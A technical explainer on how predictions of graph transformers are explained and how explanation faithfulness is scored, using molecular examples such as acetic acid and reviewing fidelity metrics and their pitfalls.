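# Explaining the predictions of graph transformers: attention, attribution and subgraph methods, and how reliable they are

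## What graph transformers are and what explaining a prediction means

A graph transformer is a neural network that applies attention, the mechanism central to large language models, to graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, a citation network is a graph of papers and references, and a tissue map is a graph of cells and the contacts between them. Graph transformers predict properties of such objects, but like most neural networks, they don't give reasons for their predictions. *Graph Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that this opacity limits the use of graph models in healthcare, justice and finance. Explanation methods try to explain a particular prediction by identifying the nodes, edges or features behind it. The parts they can identify depend on how the network processes the graph.

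### A molecule as a graph

For example, acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Without its hydrogens, it has four nodes: a methyl carbon, a carboxyl carbon and two oxygens. The carboxyl carbon is joined to the methyl carbon by a single bond, to the carbonyl oxygen by a double bond, and to the hydroxyl oxygen, whose hydrogen makes the molecule an acid, by a single bond. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which encode properties such as the element. Edges can also have features, such as the bond type.

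A node prediction is about a single atom, for instance its electric charge. An edge prediction is about a pair of atoms, for instance how easily the bond between them breaks. A graph prediction is about the whole molecule, for instance whether it is an acid. For a graph prediction, the network has to combine all its node vectors into one, either by summing or averaging them or by using an extra readout node linked to every atom.

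The older standard design is the message-passing network, in which each node draws only on its direct neighbours at every layer. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, write the update as

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \phi\Big(h_i^{\ell},\ \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \psi(h_i^{\ell}, h_j^{\ell}, e_{ij})\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of node $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{ij}$ holds the features of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$. The function $\psi$ produces a message, $\bigoplus$ pools the messages (for example, by sum or mean), and $\phi$ combines the result with the node's own vector. In acetic acid, the oxygens' features reach the methyl carbon only at the second layer, through the carboxyl carbon.

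This relay causes two problems on larger graphs. Information from many distant nodes has to be compressed into vectors of fixed size ("over-squashing"), and the node vectors become similar after many layers ("over-smoothing"). Much of the interest in graph transformers comes from the hope of avoiding both. But message passing has an advantage for explanation because the role of an edge is obvious. An edge carries messages between two nodes, and deleting it stops those messages.

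### Attention, step by step

An attention layer first multiplies each node's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the node a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The product of one node's query with another node's key is a score for that pair. A softmax then turns the scores into shares, and the node's new vector is the sum of the values in those shares. In the standard form, which Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Graph Transformers*, set out in matrix notation:

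$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q_i \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \tilde{h}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the queries and keys, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$. Suppose the hydroxyl oxygen's query has a score of 2 with the carboxyl carbon, 1 with itself and 0 with each of the other two atoms. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

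The weights in a row are never negative and always sum to one. Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*, point out that a node can therefore never "attend to nothing", even when no other node is relevant. Some node will always have the largest weight, or tie for it, whether or not it matters. A node's contribution also depends on its value vector, because the term added to the sum is $\alpha_{ij} v_j$. If $v_j$ is close to zero, the contribution is too, even when the weight is large.

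A layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and so its own attention weights, and the layer joins the heads' outputs and projects them back to the original size. The number of attention matrices is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs* (Dwivedi and Bresson, 2020) proposed a model that has 10 layers of 8 heads in its experiments, which gives 80 attention matrices for every molecule. The larger version of Graphormer, a widely used model introduced in *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?* (Ying, Cai and colleagues, 2021), has 12 layers of 32 heads, which gives 384.

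Attention is also only part of what a layer does. In Graphormer the full update is

$$h' = h + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LN}(h)), \qquad h^{\mathrm{new}} = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h'))$$

MHA is the multi-head attention just described, and FFN is a small feed-forward network that works on each node separately. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. Dwivedi and Bresson instead normalise after the additions, and allow batch normalisation as an alternative to layer normalisation. The two additions are skip connections, which add a step's input to its output. A node therefore keeps much of its own information even when its attention weight on itself is tiny. Attention rollout, which combines attention matrices across layers, adds an identity matrix to each one to account for this.

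From the second layer on, the vector at the hydroxyl oxygen already combines information from several atoms, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that atom alone.

### What becomes of an edge

The attention formula doesn't use the graph's edges. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that global attention discards the graph, so the designer has to put the structure back. According to *Attending to Graph Transformers* (Müller, Galkin and colleagues, 2023), a transformer without structural or positional information can capture nothing about a graph's structure except the number of nodes. For example, acetic acid, glycolaldehyde (a simple sugar-like compound) and methyl formate (an ester) all consist of two carbons, two oxygens and four hydrogens. If the element is the only node feature, a transformer without structural information must give all three the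 same prediction.

Graph transformers reintroduce the graph's structure in several ways, and each represents an edge differently. The representation determines whether an explanation method can score an edge and what that score refers to.

**Masking.** Dwivedi and Bresson let a node attend only to its neighbours, by restricting the sums in the attention formula to $\mathcal{N}_i$. Edges therefore determine which nodes can attend to each other. In their version for graphs with edge features, those features also multiply the raw attention score, and each edge keeps its own vector, which every layer updates. Acetic acid has three bonds and so six weights per attention matrix, one for each direction, and a bond can be scored by simply averaging its two weights. But a softmax over a single neighbour always equals 1. Each of the three outer atoms has only the carboxyl carbon as a neighbour, so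 it gives that carbon its full weight whatever the network has learned, unless the design also lets nodes attend to themselves.

**A bias on the scores.** Graphormer keeps attention between all pairs and adds two terms to the score before the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{\phi(i,j)} + c_{ij}$$

The first addition is a learned number that depends only on $\phi(i,j)$, the length of the shortest path between the two nodes. The second, $c_{ij}$, is an average over the edges on that path, where each edge contributes the product of its features and a learned vector for its position on the path. For the two oxygens of acetic acid, the path has length 2, and $c_{ij}$ mixes the single bond with the double bond. The double bond affects the bias for three of the molecule's six pairs, because their shortest paths cross it. The attention matrix has entries for pairs of atoms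 but none for the bonds themselves, so the carboxyl carbon and the carbonyl oxygen would have an attention weight even if no bond joined them.

A method can still score the bond by tracing the output back through all the bias terms, or by deleting the bond and running the model again. Deleting the bond changes several inputs at once. It disconnects the carbonyl oxygen from the rest of the molecule, so three distances change to the special value for "no path". It also changes the number of bonds at two atoms, which Graphormer uses as a separate node feature.

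**Positional encodings** are numbers that represent where a node lies in the graph. Some apply to pairs of nodes, like Graphormer's distance bias, while others are attached to individual nodes before the first layer. One common encoding gives the probability that a random walk is back at its starting node after one step, two steps and so on. In acetic acid, the two-step probability is 1 for the carboxyl carbon and 1/3 for each outer atom, so this encoding distinguishes the carboxyl carbon from the outer atoms but not the outer atoms from each other. Dwivedi and Bresson instead use eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and the node degrees. Nearby nodes tend to get similar values.

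Yuan and colleagues list two difficulties with eigenvectors. They are not unique, since flipping the sign of one gives another that is equally valid, and a repeated eigenvalue allows infinitely many choices. A small change to the graph can also alter them considerably. Even acetic acid has a repeated eigenvalue (the four are 0, 1, 1 and 2), so two programs could give the same network different but equally valid encodings of the same molecule. The encodings also don't represent edges individually. Each coordinate depends on the whole graph, so a score for the third coordinate of the methyl carbon is not a score for any bond.

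**A message-passing branch beside global attention.** GraphGPS, the framework of Rampášek, Galkin and colleagues (2022), in *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer*, runs both designs in every layer and adds the results:

$$X_M = \mathrm{MPNN}(X, E, A), \quad X_T = \mathrm{GlobalAttn}(X), \quad X^{\mathrm{new}} = \mathrm{MLP}(X_M + X_T)$$

$X$ holds the node vectors, $E$ the edge features and $A$ the list of connections. Only the message-passing branch receives the edge features, and messages there travel along edges, as before. The attention branch has access to edges only through whatever information the encodings and earlier layers have left in $X$. The layer adds the outputs of the two branches, so a map of the attention weights covers only one of them. The double bond of acetic acid could determine a prediction through the message-passing branch, which the map leaves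 out.

GraphGPS also leaves the choice of attention open. *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) examines five options, including full attention and Performer, an approximation that saves time by never writing out the attention matrix. Performer therefore leaves no weights to read directly. Liu and colleagues add a learned gate that scales each head's output after the softmax, so a weight of 0.6 may have almost no effect.

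**Edges as tokens.** *Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduces TokenGT, which feeds nodes and edges to a standard transformer as separate tokens. Acetic acid becomes four atom tokens, three bond tokens and one token for the whole molecule, so each attention matrix has 64 entries, compared with 16 if only the atoms were tokens. Each atom gets an identifier, a vector of length one that is perpendicular to all the others. An atom token contains its own identifier twice, and a bond token contains the identifiers of the two atoms it joins. The dot product of these identifier pairs is 1 if the atom belongs to the bond and 0 if it does not, so the network can use it to recover the molecule's connections.

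Here each edge has its own token, which attends to other tokens and is attended to by them. The attention weight from the whole-molecule token to the double bond's token therefore refers to the bond itself, at least in the first layer, before the vectors mix. Deletion is also cleaner with random identifiers, because removing a bond token leaves the rest of the input unchanged. With Laplacian eigenvectors, the other type of identifier that Kim and colleagues describe, removing a bond also changes the rest of the input.

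### One name for local and global models

Papers use the name "graph transformer" for models with local (masked) attention and for models with global attention, which connects all pairs of nodes. *When Does Global Attention Help?* (2025) notes that the term can mean one specific architecture or a whole class of models, and reserves it for the class with global attention. *Attention-based graph neural networks* (2026), a survey, also reserves the term for global attention and places local attention under graph attention networks, an older family. By contrast, *Relational Deep Learning* (2025) describes the early graph transformers as models that bias attention towards a node's neighbourhood.

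Researchers disagree even about how to classify individual models. Dwivedi and Bresson's attention formula sums over a node's neighbours, and they argue that this sparsity is good for learning on graphs. Yuan and colleagues accordingly list the model under masked attention. But Müller and colleagues place it among models with unchanged all-to-all attention, and Rampášek and colleagues, who include Dwivedi, call it "fully-connected". Readers therefore have to check the equations when they see a claim about how "graph transformers" behave.

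The two kinds share a mathematical form. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) shows that global attention amounts to message passing on a graph where every node is a neighbour of every other, and that a graph attention network is a transformer with its attention restricted to neighbours. A local graph transformer is therefore also a message-passing network, and findings about explanations for those networks have a fair chance of applying to it. The argument for applying them to a global model is weaker.

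One reason is that local and global attention assign weights to different pairs of nodes. Local attention assigns them only to edges of the input graph, so a plot of the weights for a molecule will follow its bonds and look chemically sensible even if the network has learned nothing. Under global attention, most weights connect nodes that have no edge between them. On a graph of 1,000 nodes and 3,000 edges, a local model produces 6,000 weights per head and layer, and a global model produces a million.

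*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that methods for explaining a node's prediction usually search only the local graph around that node. For a three-layer message-passing network, searching within three steps is enough, because information from farther away cannot reach the node. In a global graph transformer, any node may influence the result from the first layer, so a method that searches only the neighbourhood can miss the actual reason for the prediction.

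### Attention readings, attributions and subgraphs

An attention-based explanation presents the network's attention weights as measures of importance. It takes almost no extra computation because the network already calculates these weights when it makes a prediction. The analyst still has to choose which heads and layers to use and how to combine them. The result describes pairs of positions inside the network, which do not necessarily correspond to parts of the input.

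Attribution starts from one prediction and scores each node, edge or feature by how much it contributed. If a model predicts "acid" for acetic acid, the hydroxyl oxygen might score 0.5, the carbonyl oxygen 0.3 and the methyl carbon close to zero. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) groups the methods for explaining single predictions by how they obtain their scores. Some use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. Some decompose the output backwards through the layers, as relevance propagation does. Others perturb the input and compare outputs, or fit a simple surrogate model and explain that instead. The taxonomy predates most graph transformers and covers older graph networks.

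The third kind of explanation is an explanatory subgraph, a small part of the input offered as the reason for a prediction. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark of methods that perturb the input, distinguishes factual from counterfactual explanations. A factual subgraph is enough to support the prediction. Here, it might be the carboxyl carbon with its two oxygens. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. Removing the carbonyl oxygen leaves the skeleton of ethanol, which an accurate model would no longer classify as an acid. The hydroxyl oxygen is part of the factual explanation but not the counterfactual one, although neither is wrong.

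These categories overlap, since one can rank edges by attention weight or attribution and treat the top few as a subgraph. They also cut across the distinction *Graph Learning* draws between post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model, and self-explanatory models, which produce the explanation along with the prediction. Its description of post-hoc methods as working without access to the model's internal parameters is too narrow, because gradients and relevance propagation need the internals and researchers routinely apply both to finished models.

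### Faithful, stable, useful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation matches a known answer or what people consider relevant. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language models, argues for separating the two because an explanation can have either one without the other. It adds that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong prediction.

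Suppose every acid in a network's training data has two oxygens and every other molecule has at most one. The network could then score perfectly by counting oxygens. If it does, a correct explanation of why it classifies acetic acid as an acid would highlight the two oxygens and ignore the carbon, even though this looks incomplete. Highlighting the whole carboxyl group would look right to a chemist but misdescribe the network. The same network would also classify ethylene glycol as an acid, because it has two oxygens, and only the explanation based on the oxygens would help a reader predict this error. Agreement with a chemist's answer is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, unless there is independent reason to think that the network uses the chemist's rule. Fidelity scores don't require a chemist's answer, because they measure how the output changes when parts of the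 input are removed.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as renumbering the atoms of acetic acid or flipping the sign of an eigenvector. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists a related property, continuity, which means that similar cases get similar explanations. Retraining the network from a different random start is harder to judge, because the second network may reach the same predictions in a different way, and faithful explanations of the two networks should then differ. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a method that highlights every oxygen in every molecule is stable regardless of how the network makes its predictions.

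Whether an explanation helps people depends on its users. In the same framework, an explanation is relevant to the task if it offers insight that helps someone do their work better. A faithful and stable explanation can still fail to do this. A chemist already knows that the carboxyl group makes acetic acid an acid, so an explanation that highlights the group teaches them no chemistry, but it would help someone checking whether the network uses the oxygen-counting shortcut.

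## How explanations are scored

Researchers mainly score explanations by changing the input and measuring how the model's output responds, or by comparing the explanation with a known answer. Most of these scores come from work on message-passing networks. Graph transformers add a difficulty because their positional encodings also depend on the edges that a test removes.

### Fidelity and the characterisation score

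Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.90 that a molecule is mutagenic (able to cause mutations), and an explanation method offers one part of the molecule as the reason. Fidelity+ is the drop in this probability after removing that part. Fidelity− is the drop after removing everything else:

$$\text{fidelity}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{fidelity}^- = f(G) - f(S)$$

Fidelity+ is $f(G) - f(G \setminus S)$ and fidelity− is $f(G) - f(S)$, where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, $G$ is the full graph and $S$ is the explanation. If the probability is 0.90 on the full graph and 0.30 without the explanation, fidelity+ is 0.60. If it is 0.85 with the explanation alone, fidelity− is 0.05. A high fidelity+ suggests that the explanation is necessary for the prediction, and a low fidelity− suggests that it is sufficient. Researchers usually average both over many graphs.

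The characterisation score combines the two as a harmonic mean. With equal weights, as in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the example gives

$$\frac{2 \times \text{fidelity}^+ \times (1 - \text{fidelity}^-)}{\text{fidelity}^+ + (1 - \text{fidelity}^-)} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.95}{0.60 + 0.95} \approx 0.74$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so a fidelity+ of only 0.10 would reduce the score to 0.18, even though the explanation alone would still support the prediction.

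The same model outputs can give different scores, depending on the version of fidelity. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) uses predicted labels instead of probabilities. If the network labels a molecule mutagenic when the predicted probability is above 0.5, removing the explanation changes the label and keeping only the explanation does not. Fidelity+ is then 1 and fidelity− is 0, so the characterisation score rises from 0.74 to its maximum of 1.

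Fidelity also ignores the size of the explanation. An explanation that includes the whole graph trivially gets the best scores, because fidelity− is zero and removing the explanation leaves nothing. Comparisons therefore usually fix the sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026), for example, ranks explainers by their average fidelity over several sparsity levels. It tests them on GCN and GIN, two standard message-passing networks.

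Sometimes no small subgraph scores well. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) tested several explainers on a graph neural network for particle physics, and none found a subgraph that could replace the whole graph. According to the paper, when fidelity+ and fidelity− are both close to one, the prediction depends on the whole graph.

A fidelity score also needs a baseline, because removing random edges can change the output too. In 2020, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* found that most explainers for older graph networks beat random edges at sparsities of 0.6 and 0.7. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) applied one explainer, gradient saliency, to a range of graph-learning methods. The highlighted edges consistently beat random ones for only a few of these methods, including GraphSAGE, a message-passing network.

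### Activation and pruning curves

Fidelity requires a cut-off between what belongs to the explanation and what doesn't. Two other tests avoid the cut-off by using the whole ranking of nodes. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) applied both to Graphormer, the global graph transformer that adds path-length biases to its attention scores.

The activation curve starts from an empty graph and adds nodes from most to least relevant, recording the probability of the correct class after each step. A good ranking raises the probability early, so a larger area under the curve is better. Suppose the probability of "acid" for acetic acid goes from 0.10 for the empty graph to 0.30, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.90 as the four atoms are added. The area, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is about 0.60. With a worse ranking, the values might be 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, for an area of 0.33.

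The pruning curve measures how much the model's output changes as nodes are removed from the full graph, least relevant first. At each step, it plots the squared difference between the model's original logits and its new ones, where logits are the raw scores that the network converts to probabilities. If the ranking is good, the early removals barely change the output, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Nodes are ranked here by the absolute value of their relevance scores, because a node that counts strongly against the prediction also affects the output.

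Logits have no fixed scale, so pruning areas can't be compared between datasets. In the Graphormer tests, pruning in random order scored 1.95 on a set of drug-like molecules and 69.82 on handwritten digits converted to graphs.

### Overlap with a planted motif

For some datasets, researchers know which part of each graph determines its label because they inserted it. In BA-2motifs, a common synthetic benchmark, each random graph contains either a house-shaped motif or a five-node ring, and the label depends on which one it contains. One score is the number of edges in both the explanation and the motif, divided by the number in either. If an explainer selects five edges and four of them belong to the five-edge ring, the overlap is 4/6, or about 0.67. Another score is the edge AUC, the probability that the explainer ranks a random motif edge above a random edge outside the motif. Random rankings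 give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because even an accurate network may not use the motif. A network could solve BA-2motifs by detecting the rings and assigning every other graph to the house class. It would then classify a house graph by the absence of a ring, which no set of highlighted edges can show. An explainer that highlights the house would still get a perfect score.

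Benchmarks of real molecules instead use chemists' knowledge to define the correct explanation. In MUTAG, a dataset of mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, this is usually the nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens. Such answers can be incomplete, since other parts of the molecules may also predict the label. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a chemical benchmark that tests explainers on message-passing networks, notes that methods which learn a mask over the graph are optimised to preserve the model's prediction, not to locate the pattern. A low overlap with the expected answer therefore doesn't prove that such a method is unfaithful.

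### Why removal tests can mislead

Removal tests also have a serious flaw, known as the out-of-distribution problem. A graph with parts missing can look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. In MUTAG, for example, an explanation consisting of the nitro group has two edges, far fewer than a normal molecule, and the network was not trained to classify such fragments.

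*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) shows the effect on a GIN trained on MUTAG. The network's internal vectors for explanatory fragments of toxic molecules were closer to its vectors for whole non-toxic molecules than to those for whole toxic ones, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic. This would worsen the explanation's Fidelity− score, even if the fragments were the reason for the original predictions.

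They also scored three artificial explainers on several datasets. One highlighted the known answer, one chose edges at random, and the third highlighted everything except the known answer. On digit images converted to graphs, the third had by far the best fidelity−. On BA-2motifs, the random explainer came first. These results alone don't prove that fidelity is wrong, because the networks might not use the known answers. But the rankings also depended on how they removed edges. Deleting edges and setting their weights to zero gave different top-three explainers on all but one dataset.

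On a synthetic dataset of house and grid motifs, Amara and colleagues removed the edges outside the motifs first, and the network's accuracy fell. After they fine-tuned the network on the reduced graphs, the same removals caused no loss of accuracy. The network therefore did not need those edges to solve the task, and the earlier drop came largely from the unfamiliar shape of the reduced graphs.

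### Proposed repairs

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the altered graphs close to the originals by removing fewer edges. Its version of fidelity+ deletes a random 10% of the explanation's edges instead of all of them, and its version of fidelity− deletes a random 10% of the edges outside the explanation. Both average over 50 random samples.

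To test this, they started from known motifs and made the explanations steadily worse by dropping motif edges and adding irrelevant ones. A good fidelity+ measure should fall as the explanation moves away from the motif, so the ideal rank correlation between fidelity+ and distance from the motif is −1.

| Dataset | GCN, plain fidelity+ | GCN, repaired | GIN, plain fidelity+ | GIN, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
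| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Plain fidelity+ had the wrong sign in four of the eight cases, while the repaired version had the wrong sign only for GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network generalises poorly on this node-level task. The network also may not rely on the planted grids, in which case a faithful score should not track them. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it uses a measure of plausibility to validate a measure of faithfulness.

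The repair also makes the test weaker. If each edge has a 10% chance of removal, a two-edge explanation such as the nitro group stays intact in 81% of the samples. The resulting fidelity+ scores are small, ranging from 0.003 to 0.040 for six explainers applied to a GCN on MUTAG.

**Fine-tuning.** Amara and colleagues remove the top-ranked edges from every graph, fine-tune the network on what remains, and then measure its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the more informative the removed edges. This test reversed some earlier conclusions on GIN and GAT (a graph attention network). GradCAM and integrated gradients, which are both based on gradients, and occlusion, which removes parts one at a time, were no better than random edges on most datasets, although plain fidelity had ranked such methods highly.

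But fine-tuning changes the network that made the original prediction. The test measures whether the remaining graph still contains enough information for the task, and real molecules often contain the same information in several places. On MUTAG, the network still reached 85% accuracy with half the edges removed at random. An edge that the original network relied on could therefore seem unimportant because the fine-tuned network has learned to use a substitute.

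*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the explanation back into a realistic graph before querying the model. One network reconstructs the explanation, and a second generates a varied version of the rest of the graph. The networks are trained to make the combined graph resemble the original data. The explainer then learns from the model's prediction for this proxy graph rather than for the explanation alone.

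To check how realistic the proxies were, Chen and colleagues compared three statistics of the graphs, such as the number of neighbours per node. On MUTAG, the summed distance from the original graphs was 1.03 for the known explanations and 0.32 for the proxies. For a three-layer GCN, the method's edge AUC on MUTAG was 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the best competing method. It also led on the other five datasets, where its lowest score was 0.76. Edge AUC measures overlap with the known explanations, so these gains don't directly show greater faithfulness. The generated background could also contain evidence for the label, which would make a poor explanation seem sufficient. *Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach and again reports better explanations.

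**Small changes.** Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, avoid large removals altogether. They treat an explanation as a simple model of how the output responds to slight changes in node features and edge weights, and score its error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta p - \Delta F)^2\big]$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the actual change in the network's output and $\Delta p$ is the change that the explanation predicts. On GCNs, their explainer had errors up to three orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods, but they designed it to minimise this quantity. The score is also weak evidence of what would happen if an edge were absent, and it is hard to apply to Graphormer, where path lengths change in whole steps.

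### What removal means in a graph transformer

In a message-passing network, deleting an edge can affect only the nodes within reach of the network's layers. That reach is 16 steps in the network that *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) compares with two graph transformers. In the transformers, deleting an edge can affect any node, partly because the positional encodings also depend on the edge.

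Cutting one bond in a ring of six carbon atoms, as in benzene, turns the ring into a chain. The distance between the two atoms at the cut grows from 1 to 5, and two other pairs go from 2 to 4, so Graphormer's distance bias changes for three of the fifteen pairs. In the random-walk encoding, the probability of returning after two steps rises from 0.50 to 0.75 for the two atoms next to the ends, although neither of them lost a bond. With Laplacian eigenvectors, the change spreads across the molecule, because the first informative eigenvector now runs from one end of the chain to the other. *GraphiT* (2021) notes that eigenvectors from different graphs are not comparable in principle, so it isn't clear how to measure the size of this change.

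After deleting an edge, a tester can recalculate the positional encodings or keep the old ones. Recalculating gives the model a consistent description of the reduced graph, but the change in output then combines the edge's direct effect with its indirect effect through the encodings. It may also reflect encodings that are unfamiliar to the model. For a molecule, this test shows what the model would predict without a bond, but it doesn't isolate the bond's own contribution.

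If the tester deletes an edge but keeps the old encodings, they still contain information about that edge. For example, the distance bias may still place two atoms one step apart when there is no longer a bond between them. The network can use this to recover some of the missing structure, so fidelity+ will tend to understate the edge's importance. Fidelity− may look too good because the explanation that remains still contains information about the rest of the graph. The input is also contradictory in a way that no training graph was.

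A removal test can easily keep old encodings by accident. Dwivedi and Bresson compute the Laplacian eigenvectors for every graph in advance, so a test that edits only the list of edges would reuse them. Outside explanation research, one paper keeps the original encodings and another updates them. *Graph Masked Autoencoders with Transformers* (2022), a pre-training method built on Graphormer, hides node features but calculates node degrees and path lengths from the whole graph. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) removes nodes one by one as part of its algorithm and updates path lengths after each removal. It avoids Laplacian eigenvectors because they become outdated as nodes are removed and updating them takes a lot of computation.

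The effect of removing a node on attention also depends on how it is removed. In the acetic acid example, the hydroxyl oxygen gives weights of about 0.61 to the carboxyl carbon, 0.22 to itself and 0.08 to each of the other two atoms. Taking the carboxyl carbon out of the softmax raises the oxygen's weight on itself to 0.58 and its weights on the other two atoms to 0.21 each. If the carbon's vector is set to zero instead, the carbon still receives a weight of 0.17 but contributes nothing. The two methods give the oxygen different vectors and may lead to different predictions.

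Published tests rarely include these details. Ali and colleagues specify that the activation test adds nodes to an empty graph and that the pruning test applies a mask, but they don't say whether Graphormer's path lengths come from the original graph or the reduced one. Zheng, Amara and their colleagues do specify how they remove edges, but they test only message-passing networks, where the question of path lengths doesn't arise. A fidelity score for a graph transformer is hard to interpret until researchers report results with both sets of path lengths.

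### Faithfulness metrics are not interchangeable

Even without positional encodings, the choice of changes can decide the result. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, write the common measures of sufficiency in one form:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big]$$

$G'$ is a changed graph that still contains the explanation, $p$ determines which changes the test makes and how often, and $d$ measures the difference between the two outputs. A low value means the explanation is sufficient. Plain fidelity− deletes everything outside the explanation, the repaired version deletes only a random part of that, and a third metric only sets node features to zero. Measures of necessity have the same form, but they change the explanation and leave the rest of the graph alone.

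Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, using a different set of changes can move the score across its entire range. For example, suppose a network classifies a molecule as an acid if it has exactly two oxygens, and the explanation for acetic acid is its two oxygens. If the test deletes carbons, the prediction never changes, so the explanation seems perfectly sufficient. If the test instead replaces the carbons with a fragment that contains another oxygen, the prediction always changes, and the same explanation seems completely insufficient.

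They also compared three message-passing models that produce their own explanations, using sufficiency scores rescaled so that higher is better. When the test could swap in parts of other graphs, LECI scored 81 and GSAT scored 78. When it could only remove edges, GSAT led with 84 to LECI's 82. The gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so this reversal is weaker evidence than the proof.

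They also show that fidelity+ can give an explanation the same score with or without irrelevant edges. When a one-layer message-passing network makes a prediction for the first node in a long chain, only the edge to the second node matters. An explanation consisting of just that edge gets the same fidelity+ as one consisting of the entire chain, since removing either cuts off the first node. The repaired version by Zheng and colleagues doesn't solve this, because the relevant edge has the same chance of removal however many irrelevant edges the explanation includes.

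Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of the explanation's edges, based on the average graph size in the dataset. If the explanation includes irrelevant edges, some deletions remove those instead of relevant ones, which lowers the score. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the repaired fidelity+ rose only from 18 to 21, while their measure of necessity fell from 54 to 34.

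They also show that a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. Some message-passing networks are injective, which means that different inputs always lead to different internal results. Every part of the graph within reach then has some effect on the output, so the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph for a graph prediction, or the entire neighbourhood that the layers can reach for a node prediction. These explanations are the same whatever the network has learned. The proof for node predictions assumes local aggregation. Global attention puts every node within reach, so a similar argument would make the whole graph the only strictly faithful explanation of a node prediction too. Useful explanations therefore have to leave out parts whose effects fall below some threshold, which someone has to choose.

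### Scoring explanations by generalisation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose testing explanations by training new models with them. They reason that the true cause of a label should remain predictive when other properties of the data change, so an explanation that identifies this cause should help a model generalise to unfamiliar graphs.

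They first extract the most common connected pattern from an explainer's results and mark every place where it occurs. They then train a new network with a penalty that discourages it from responding to unmarked nodes. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative change in accuracy on graphs from a different distribution, such as heavier molecules:

$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \mathrm{Perf}_{\text{baseline}}}{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100\%$$

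If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.77, the score is 10%. The study covered 11,200 trained models, using eight explainers and four message-passing designs. With known answers as the guide, GATs improved in all the main comparisons, by 0.01% to 10.58%. Explanations from real explainers helped less. On MUTAG, most explainers had positive scores, but one gradient method worsened generalisation under two of the four shifts.

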